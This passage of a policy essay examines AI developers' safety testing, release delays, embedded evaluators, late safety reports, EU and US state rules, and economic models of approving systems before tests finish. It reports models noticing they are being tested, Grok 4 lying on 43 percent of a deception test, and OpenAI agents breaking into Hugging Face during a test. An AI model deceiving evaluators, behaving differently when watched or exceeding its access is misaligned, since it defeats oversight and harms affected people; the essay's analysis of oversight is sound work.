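One step was to hold back releases. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, said Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that it had put off only some of its frontier models, until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also referred to "some" launches, so Anthropic probably held back only some models.

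Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It said no particular incident had prompted the delay. It was moving well over 100 technical employees to security, alignment and monitoring, and building restricted computing systems to make its most sensitive model weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects would continue. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

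Amodei considered the six-week delay a substantial concession because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, though six weeks is a short time to make a company safer. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic gives up about as much progress in six weeks of delay as it would have in twelve weeks in 2025. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement.

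Anthropic's third measure is a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to develop more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their successors without human involvement. Safety work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

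These measures differ in how much they depend on evidence. The hold on releases ends only when certain conditions are met, though Anthropic has not said exactly what they are. The training delay may start to work the same way in January, if the company really is prepared to extend it. The 14-day wait ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has found. It gives testers time to find a problem before the new model starts helping to build the next one, but it needs a second rule stating which findings would extend it.

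### The developer as its own judge

The company that wants to pass these gates also controls them, a weakness they all share. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The November account says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about moving between stages.

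The developer can also change the rule. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company also promised to define each level before reaching the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without publishing the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

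In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Anthropic deserves credit for slowing down alone that November, but it became less cautious and then more cautious because its leaders changed their minds, and they could do so again.

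Developers reasonably reply that nobody knows enough to write permanent rules. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" that it will update as it learns about risks and safeguards. A standard fixed in 2023 might have barely covered hundreds of agents working together, and OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. This is a strong argument for letting companies tighten their rules quickly, but a weaker one for letting them loosen a rule just as a model is about to break it.

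Amodei wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution", in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants independent audits of risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and regulators with the power to block training or deployment. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he has also suggested checkpoints at which a model that reached a given capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance. Such checkpoints would let someone other than the developer stop a model from advancing.

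thezvi's main objection is that tests and audits accomplish little unless a bad result has consequences. He also suspects that a company determined to game a required risk report could do so without much difficulty.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this.

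GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains the appeal of this approach. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release, through the same kind of access a customer has. They could not see how the developer used the model internally or whether its monitoring worked, and the failures that mattered in July were in those two areas.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organizations can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and access to staff, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. California had recently sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face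 break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms that govern Apollo's independence. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

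These publication terms are fairly good. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He later made a similar complaint about the wider industry. The arrangement also falls short of GovAI's recommendations for continuous assessment and detailed reports at least every quarter, since Apollo's pilot ends after four months.

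Such access allowed METR to estimate Anthropic's doubled pace, which no test of a released model would have revealed. But access does not give an evaluator the power to stop a release. GovAI also recommends a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. Without one, an evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw the day before a launch can warn the company's leaders and describe the flaw in a report months later, but the leaders may launch anyway.

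## AI safety reports published after release and the rules on when they are due

In the spring and summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major AI model without a safety report. Critics suspected that the companies had skipped the tests as well, but a missing report can have several explanations:

- With a missing test, the developer releases the model without having checked for some danger, so users face a risk that nobody has measured.
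- With a late report, the developer tested the model in time but published the results only after release. The delay doesn't make the model more dangerous, but no outsider can check the decision to release it.
- With a rushed test, the developer tested the model before release, but too quickly to learn much.

From outside, a late report and a missing test look the same until the report comes out, and sometimes even after that.

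### Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "experimental" release

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. 9to5Google reported that Google called the model experimental and offered it first to Gemini Advanced subscribers and in AI Studio, its site for developers. On April 2, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week later, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

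Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days after the model's launch, on April 16. In it, Google said that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and that a full technical report would follow once the model family was generally available. The opening paragraph of the version Google published on May 9 no longer mentioned the report on dangerous capabilities.

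Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, complained that the six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought this suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing, but acknowledged that it might have finished and now be withholding results until a model's full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, gives some support to the second explanation, reporting that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

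Google's technical report eventually stated that the model had not reached any "Critical Capability Level", Google's term for a dangerous level of skill, according to a bilingual copy of the report, *gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025). This is consistent with Google's claim that it had tested the model in time, but doesn't prove it, because tests finished in May could have given the same result.

Calling a model a preview instead of a product doesn't change the answers its users get. Calling this model experimental would have been a better excuse if Google had limited access to it, but by mid-April the company was offering it widely to American college students.

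Google said any suggestion that it had broken its promises was "inaccurate". In 2023 it had pledged at the White House to publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations, and it made similar pledges to the G7 countries and at a summit in Seoul. None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from these pledges sets a deadline, and without one a pledge to publish is hard to break.

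### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and did not plan to publish a system card for it. A spokesperson said this was because the model "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

The argument has some merit, because a weaker model probably can't do much more harm than a stronger one already tested and found safe enough, and testing every minor version from scratch would waste effort. But OpenAI didn't release o3 and o4-mini, or their safety report, until two days after GPT-4.1. Kahn and Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that had shown some risks, though not enough to stop its release. Nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to stop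 its release.

A model's rank on capability benchmarks is also a poor guide to how well it resists misuse. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI sells these tests, so it benefits from alarming results.

More scores came out when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT the following month. The model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, behind o3 and even the small GPT-4o-mini, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. On jailbreaks collected from people, it scored 0.96. A customer building a product on GPT-4.1 would have wanted to know these results in April, though they don't show that the model was dangerous.

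### Grok 4's six weeks without a report

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, noted the next day that it had no model card. xAI did not tell Fortune whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks worked for a competitor, but his questions were reasonable, and Hendrycks's statement did not answer them.

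xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the release. It was the company's first, according to ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. In one test of practical virology, human experts scored 22.1 percent, while Grok 4 scored 60 percent through the programming interface and 71 percent in the consumer app. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory protocols. A high score of this kind shows knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, not that anyone has used it that way. But these were the results that outsiders most needed before the release.

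xAI responded to the risk with filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. The card does not say when xAI ran the tests or switched on the filters. It also credits much of the model's good behavior to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before every conversation. An update to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* states that xAI apparently added the instructions against misuse to the prompt in late August. If so, Grok 4's problem was more than a late report, because the public used the model for weeks without one of the safeguards that the card relied on.

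Under xAI's risk policy, a model was acceptable if it lied less than half the time on a set of 1,000 questions designed to tempt it to lie. Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time. xAI published the policy and the score at about the same time, after releasing the model, so nobody could check whether it had set the limit before seeing the score. ailabwatch argued that the test had almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks the policy was supposed to control.

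xAI was quicker with its next model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated September 19, the day the model came out, and states that the company evaluated it before release. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

But xAI's testing did not improve as much as its punctuality. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, gave xAI a D− for risk assessment. The institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, found no procedure at xAI linking bad test results to release decisions.

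### Tests that took days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety evaluators only days to test its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, using automated tests and near-final versions of the models.

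Automation speeds up some tests. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so testers can do more in a week now than they could in 2023. But automation can't shorten an experiment in which novices spend days planning a task with the model's help. It also doesn't save much time when testers find something strange and have to design a new experiment to understand it.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures on how long outsiders had to test models before release. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. Developers also disclosed no figure for many models. These are some of the entries since 2025:

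| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
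| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures show no sign that testing got longer in early 2026, and it may have got shorter. They don't support a stronger conclusion because different organizations tested for different things. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most serious risks. Only GPT-5 came close among the recent models, since METR received its first version four weeks before the launch.

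Twelve days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received a first version. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often remarked during preliminary tests that someone was testing it, so its good behavior proved little. Apollo thought that better experiments would take a long time to develop and declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

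Since 2025, some AI developers have published safety reports sooner. OpenAI published a system card with each stage of GPT-5.6's release in 2026, and xAI ended its six-week delay in publishing reports, but neither change gave testers more time. The evaluators OpenAI admitted in November 2026 may avoid this shortage of time because they can start work while a model is still in training.

### Claude Opus 4 and the unfinished test

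Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, before determining whether the model needed the third level of protection under the company's policy. The policy required that level for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model, but it could not clearly do so for Opus 4 and said it needed more detailed study to decide.

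Anthropic released the model without waiting for that study, using third-level protection as a precaution. Classifiers scanned conversations for help with such weapons and blocked it, and the company tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

The model was released before a test was finished, as were California's voting machines and HealthCare.gov. The cases differ in what the developer assumed until the test was done. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a model is over the threshold for stronger safeguards, and the test needs another three months. If the developer assumes the model will pass, there is a one-in-ten chance that the public is exposed to a dangerous model with light safeguards for those months. If it assumes the model will fail, there is a nine-in-ten chance that users get some unnecessary refusals during that time. The second mistake is more likely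 but much less harmful, and the developer can correct it completely by removing the extra safeguards.

Assuming the worse result until a test is finished also gives the developer a reason to finish it. A developer that has added costly safeguards to a model may be able to drop them if the test goes well, whereas a drug company with an accelerated approval can lose sales when its trial ends.

Releasing a model under stricter safeguards before testing is finished works only if those safeguards exist and suit the danger. A filter for questions about weapons would not have helped if the unfinished test had concerned the model's honesty. The developer also has to rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, as Anthropic said it had done for Opus 4.

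### What the EU code requires, and when

In the European Union, the deadline for a safety report no longer depends on company promises. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice or in some other way.

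Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It must then give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a "Model Report" by the time of release. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what could invalidate that reasoning, and how the developer tested the model.

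A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the wider risks from AI. The exception does not give the developer more time for testing, because it cannot honestly explain why the risks are acceptable until it has finished assessing them.

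The 2025 cases give a sense of how generous this allowance is. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after launch, and xAI published its card for Grok 4 after 30. The comparison is loose because a Model Report is much more detailed than either card and goes to a regulator rather than the public. Developers only have to publish a summary of the report, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

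The code also comes closer than any of the American laws to making a release wait for a test. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows a developer to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they are not, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withdraw it. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it before launch.

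The EU AI Act's duties applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. Models released before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply, when few people are likely to be using them.

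### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier" models, defined by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outsiders were involved. These developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

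SB 53 would make a release like Grok 4's riskier for the company if the model were large enough for the law to cover. Calling the model experimental would probably not help, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, which describes a release to a few dozen testers better than one to millions of subscribers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

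| Rule | What triggers it | When the report is due | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code | Putting a model with systemic risk on the EU market | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
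| New York, RAISE Act | Deploying a frontier model, from 2027 | Before or at deployment | A new state office, with the attorney general bringing cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A fine of $1 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the state laws rely more on the company's wish to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. They also depend on what the company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent.

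Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. They also noted that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. The law may give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise to stop when a test reaches a certain score but can hardly break a promise to consider its options.

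Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, and developers could release several more generations of models before then. In California, SB 813 as introduced in 2025 would have had the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. A certified developer would have had a defense against lawsuits over harm caused by the model. Certification would have been voluntary, so developers could still have released models without it. If developers could choose their certifier, the certifiers might compete to be lenient.

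None of these rules requires an independent body to find that a model has passed a test before the model is released, and the federal executive order of June 2026 is voluntary. Developers must now assess their models and report on time, which addresses late reports and, in Europe, missing tests. Rushed tests are harder to prohibit. The EU's 20 business days are guidance on what is usually appropriate, so a developer can argue that its model needed less time.

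### What testing after release can find

People use a model in ways its developer did not think to test. Soon after Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When they asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a joke about an earlier version of Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler". Nolan reported that xAI investigated both problems and changed the model's instructions. Users did not need a clever attack to find either problem, but a standard set of test questions could easily have missed both.

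Outsiders also invent new attacks after a release, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The EU code encourages this work by requiring developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

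A model can also change after it is tested, so earlier results may no longer apply. The earlier Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, and Willison noted that xAI blamed instructions missing from the set it had published. Bankston warned that versions of a model adapted for a particular job, such as coding, can behave very differently from the original. Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier assessment must complete a new one before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

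### What it cannot find

Testing after release finds many problems only after they have affected someone. The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are short: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. But they start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which is after the harm has happened.

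Monitoring also does not cover the computers of people who have downloaded an open model, because the developer can search only its own records for misuse.

Some models recognize tests, which creates a different difficulty. A red team that attacks a model after release is still testing it, and the model may notice, as Opus 4.6 did before its launch. Records of ordinary use are more reliable here because the model has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI compared real use with similar tests and found that some models heeded warnings more often in real use. But ordinary use seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so years of good behavior in routine work would not show how it would act if it had that chance.

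When monitoring shows that a developer's reasons for releasing a model no longer hold, the code gives the developer "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report. The developer may need time to investigate, but the model can stay on the market in the meantime, and the code sets no deadline for the investigation.

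## When postponing a test can be justified

Leaving a system in use while a test or investigation is unfinished makes sense if the good it does in the meantime outweighs the harm it might do. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how easily that balance can change.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a system provides 10 units of benefit a month. It has a 20 percent chance of having a serious defect, which would also cause 40 units of harm a month. A perfect test takes six months, and if the system fails, the authority withdraws it at once.

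If the authority tests first, nobody gains or loses anything for six months. If it approves first, the expected gain over those months is

6 × (10 − 0.2 × 40) = 12

Under both policies, a sound system is in use after the test and a defective one is not. Approving first is therefore better by 12 units.

Now suppose the postponed test finishes six months late. An authority that had tested first would have kept a defective system out, but the one that approved early still has it in use. Each month, a defective system does 40 units of harm and 10 of good, so the extra loss is

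6 × 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 36

and approving first ends up worse by 24 units. A delay of only two months is enough to wipe out the early gain.

This calculation assumes that the early approval caused the delay. If the test would have been six months late anyway, perhaps because the laboratory was short of staff, testing first would have kept a probably useful system out of use for a year, and approving first would be better by 24 units. The result therefore depends on how much longer the test takes because the product is already on sale. Drug companies have missed the agreed dates for most of their confirmatory trials, but that doesn't show how many trials would have been late if sales had depended on the results.

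The answer also depends on the chance of a defect, which officials know least about before the test. At 25 percent, approving first gains nothing. At 30 percent, it loses 12 units even if the test is on time. An official who can't tell whether the chance is nearer 10 percent or 30 percent doesn't know whether approving first helps.

### Giving a few users access first

If 10 percent of users get the system and the rest wait for the test, the expected gain falls from 12 units to 1.2, provided the test then finishes on time. But the full 12 units also depend on the test finishing on time, and a company that already has all its customers has little reason to finish it.

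Suppose the company earns 5 units a month from full access, whether or not the system is defective. After full approval, finishing the test cannot raise its earnings and has a 20 percent chance of ending them, so finishing costs the company an average of 1 unit a month. With 10 percent access, the company earns 0.5 units a month now and has an 80 percent chance of earning 5 after the test. Finishing then raises its earnings by an average of 3.5 units a month, nearly as much as the 4 units a company with no sales would gain. In this example, the company gains from finishing as long as the share of users with access is smaller than the chance of passing.

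If full approval has more than a 30 percent chance of a six-month delay, the small release is the better choice, assuming its own test is on time. But the people left out of the small release may press the authority to open the system to everyone and skip the test.

### When a failed test does not end use

The calculation so far assumes that the authority withdraws every defective system immediately. If half of them stay in use after a bad result, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 30, or 3 units a month, which cancels the original gain of 12 after four months.

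A six-month grace period, like California's, leads to an expected loss of 36 units, the same as a six-month delay in testing. With both the delay and the grace period, approving first is worse than testing first by 60 units. Testing first avoids the loss from withdrawal because nobody depends on the system yet.

### Weak tests and lasting harm

Three changes to the example make a large difference. Each calculation assumes that the full test finishes on time.

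| Change to the example | Calculation | Compared with testing first |
|---|---|---|
| The authority runs a one-month test that catches half of all defects, then approves the system while the other five months of testing continue | 5 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30) | +25 |
| A defective system does as much harm again after its withdrawal | 6 × (10 − 0.2 × 80) | −36 |
| Only 10 percent of users get access, but a defect does as much harm as if everyone had it | 6 × (0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 40) | −42 |

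Running a short test before approval is by far the best of these arrangements. It more than doubles the gain from early approval, and the authority still has a net gain of 7 units even if the rest of the testing is six months late. The election agency's emergency waiver also requires some testing first. But some tests cannot be split this way. For example, a trial that measures survival produces very little information in its first month.

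A weak test is less worth waiting for. If the full six-month test catches only half of all defects, delaying it by six months leads to a loss of 18 units instead of 36. A system that passes this test still has a one-in-nine chance of being defective, so the authority needs to keep monitoring the system whether or not it waits for the test. CIBER's late review of the Diebold code was a weak test of this kind.

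The second change in the table covers harm that continues after the system is shut down. If a website closes, a thief who has copied its users' records still has them. Counting only the harm done while the system runs can make a bad decision look good.

In the third case, the small release is much worse than full approval, because it loses most of the benefit without reducing the danger. For example, one person with help from an AI model might be enough to make a biological weapon, and one thief can copy a model's weights. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so limiting the number of customers would not have prevented it. In such cases, it is better to remove the dangerous function for everyone or to finish the test.

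### Where the economic models disagree

Economists have studied this choice with more general models. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about where information comes from and whether the decision is reversible.

Henry and colleagues assume that all evidence is public and that withdrawal costs nothing. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, but the company earns the same from it either way. Without regulation, the company would skip testing, launch at once and never withdraw the product.

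In this model, an ideal regulator uses three thresholds for the probability that a product is good. It abandons an untested product below the lowest threshold, approves one above the highest, and withdraws an approved product that falls below the middle one. Evidence too weak to justify approval can therefore be strong enough to keep a product on the market. This gives some support to companies like Makena's owner, but in the model, new evidence keeps arriving while people use the product. Getting new evidence on Makena would have required another trial.

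The best mix of rules depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If the maker captures all the benefit, holding it liable for harm is enough. If others gain a lot, liability discourages companies from developing useful products. Once the benefit to others passes a certain point, the regulator should drop liability, approve products on weaker evidence and be more reluctant to withdraw them, so that companies keep experimenting.

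This is a serious argument for lenient approval, but it concerns how much evidence to require, not whether to let a company deliver required evidence late. It also assumes that withdrawing approval works in practice. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that poor reporting hampers the monitoring of drugs after approval, and that the US aviation regulator rarely grounds aircraft. Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that undoing an activity is costly, which is more realistic for voting machines.

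Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, go further and assume that some decisions cannot be undone. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns about the danger by waiting, no matter how few sectors use the technology.

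The best policy is then to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. In a numerical example with a 20 percent chance of disaster and half of all sectors unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of that damage. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time can be better than no regulation.

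Those decades follow from the assumption that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. A defect that a laboratory can find in six months does not justify waiting 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman still find gradual adoption best when the damage is smaller than the benefit, but in that case a faster-improving technology should spread sooner.

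In the main reply, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that time alone does not reveal the danger. In his two-period model, the more people use AI in the first period, the more likely any harm is to become apparent. If people can stop using it, rapid adoption brings both the benefits and evidence of any harm sooner. It can even be worth adopting a technology that looks harmful on average.

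In the worked example, with a 30 percent chance of a defect, six months of use loses 12 units on average. But suppose no test can find the defect and six months of use will reveal it. There is a 70 percent chance that the system is sound and will bring 10 units a month from then on, so on average the authority recovers its loss in less than two more months. If it requires proof of safety before approval, it will never get the proof or the benefit, because only use can reveal the defect.

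Gans reaches more cautious conclusions when adoption is irreversible. A regulator inclined to adopt the technology should then hold back, while one inclined to refuse it may want to try it on a small scale. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm without anybody using the technology, the need to learn is no reason to hurry adoption.

His argument is strongest for harms that depend on how people respond to a technology. His example is AI in schools, which could discourage students by making assessment harder but could also give them new ways to learn. A short laboratory study would probably miss these long-term effects. The argument is weak for security flaws because ordinary use seldom reveals them.

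*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people can learn about both by using it and by waiting. In the model, a company can expand the technology's use but never reduce it. The company may know more than the regulator, and it takes more risk than society would want. No rule protects better against the worst case than a cap on how fast use may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Other rules protect equally well, but this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace.

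That is close to a staged release with gates and is good support for the idea. But the result does not determine where to set the cap, and the model assumes enforcement.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote in June 2026 that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, though that doesn't show a 2023 pause would have helped.

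### What waiting is worth

In most of these models, waiting helps only because people learn more about the danger, but it can also give them time to reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and doing safety research. A regulator can guarantee limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how far development falls behind schedule only if it knows that safety research is at least somewhat productive, and nobody has measured that productivity.

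Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Safety research has to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to it. The work takes about 17 months, and the schedule allows 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, 30 months is not enough. The scenario shows why we can learn little from the length of a delay alone, though its numbers are not estimates of the real risk.

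Gan also separates two kinds of danger. One comes from running a model and grows with every month of use. The other comes from creating a more capable model and depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. Slowing down reduces the second kind only if somebody uses the time to make the next model safer. By this reasoning, the value of Anthropic's six-week delay depends on what is achieved by the employees it moved to safety and security work.

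The value of postponing a test, like that of delaying approval, depends on what is done in the meantime. Delaying approval by six months is worthwhile if a laboratory is testing the system or engineers are repairing it, but not if the application is just waiting in a queue.

### Conditions for postponing a test

The calculations and models suggest six conditions.

**Waiting must hurt someone other than the applicant.** Early approval gains 12 units in the example only because people go without something useful during the test. A company's lost sales are not enough. An applicant can create an emergency by applying late, and officials who have to hold an election may then feel they have no choice. More applicants will do this if they learn that it leads to an easier approval. The authority should therefore ask users what they would do without the system, and whether the old one could serve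 for a few more months.

The authority should run the quickest and most revealing tests first and write down what chance of a defect it is assuming for the rest. That number is a guess, but approving the system also assumes one, and writing it down lets other experts challenge it. If the plausible range includes the point at which early approval starts to do harm, the authority should treat the system as if it had failed and apply the corresponding safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

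**The interim safeguard must work against defects that nobody has found yet.** Safeguards normally address known threats, but some detect errors by checking the outcome. For example, a hand count of well-guarded paper ballots can reveal a wrong total whatever caused it. Removing a system's most dangerous functions also protects against many unknown defects. If no such safeguard exists, the authority should finish the test first.

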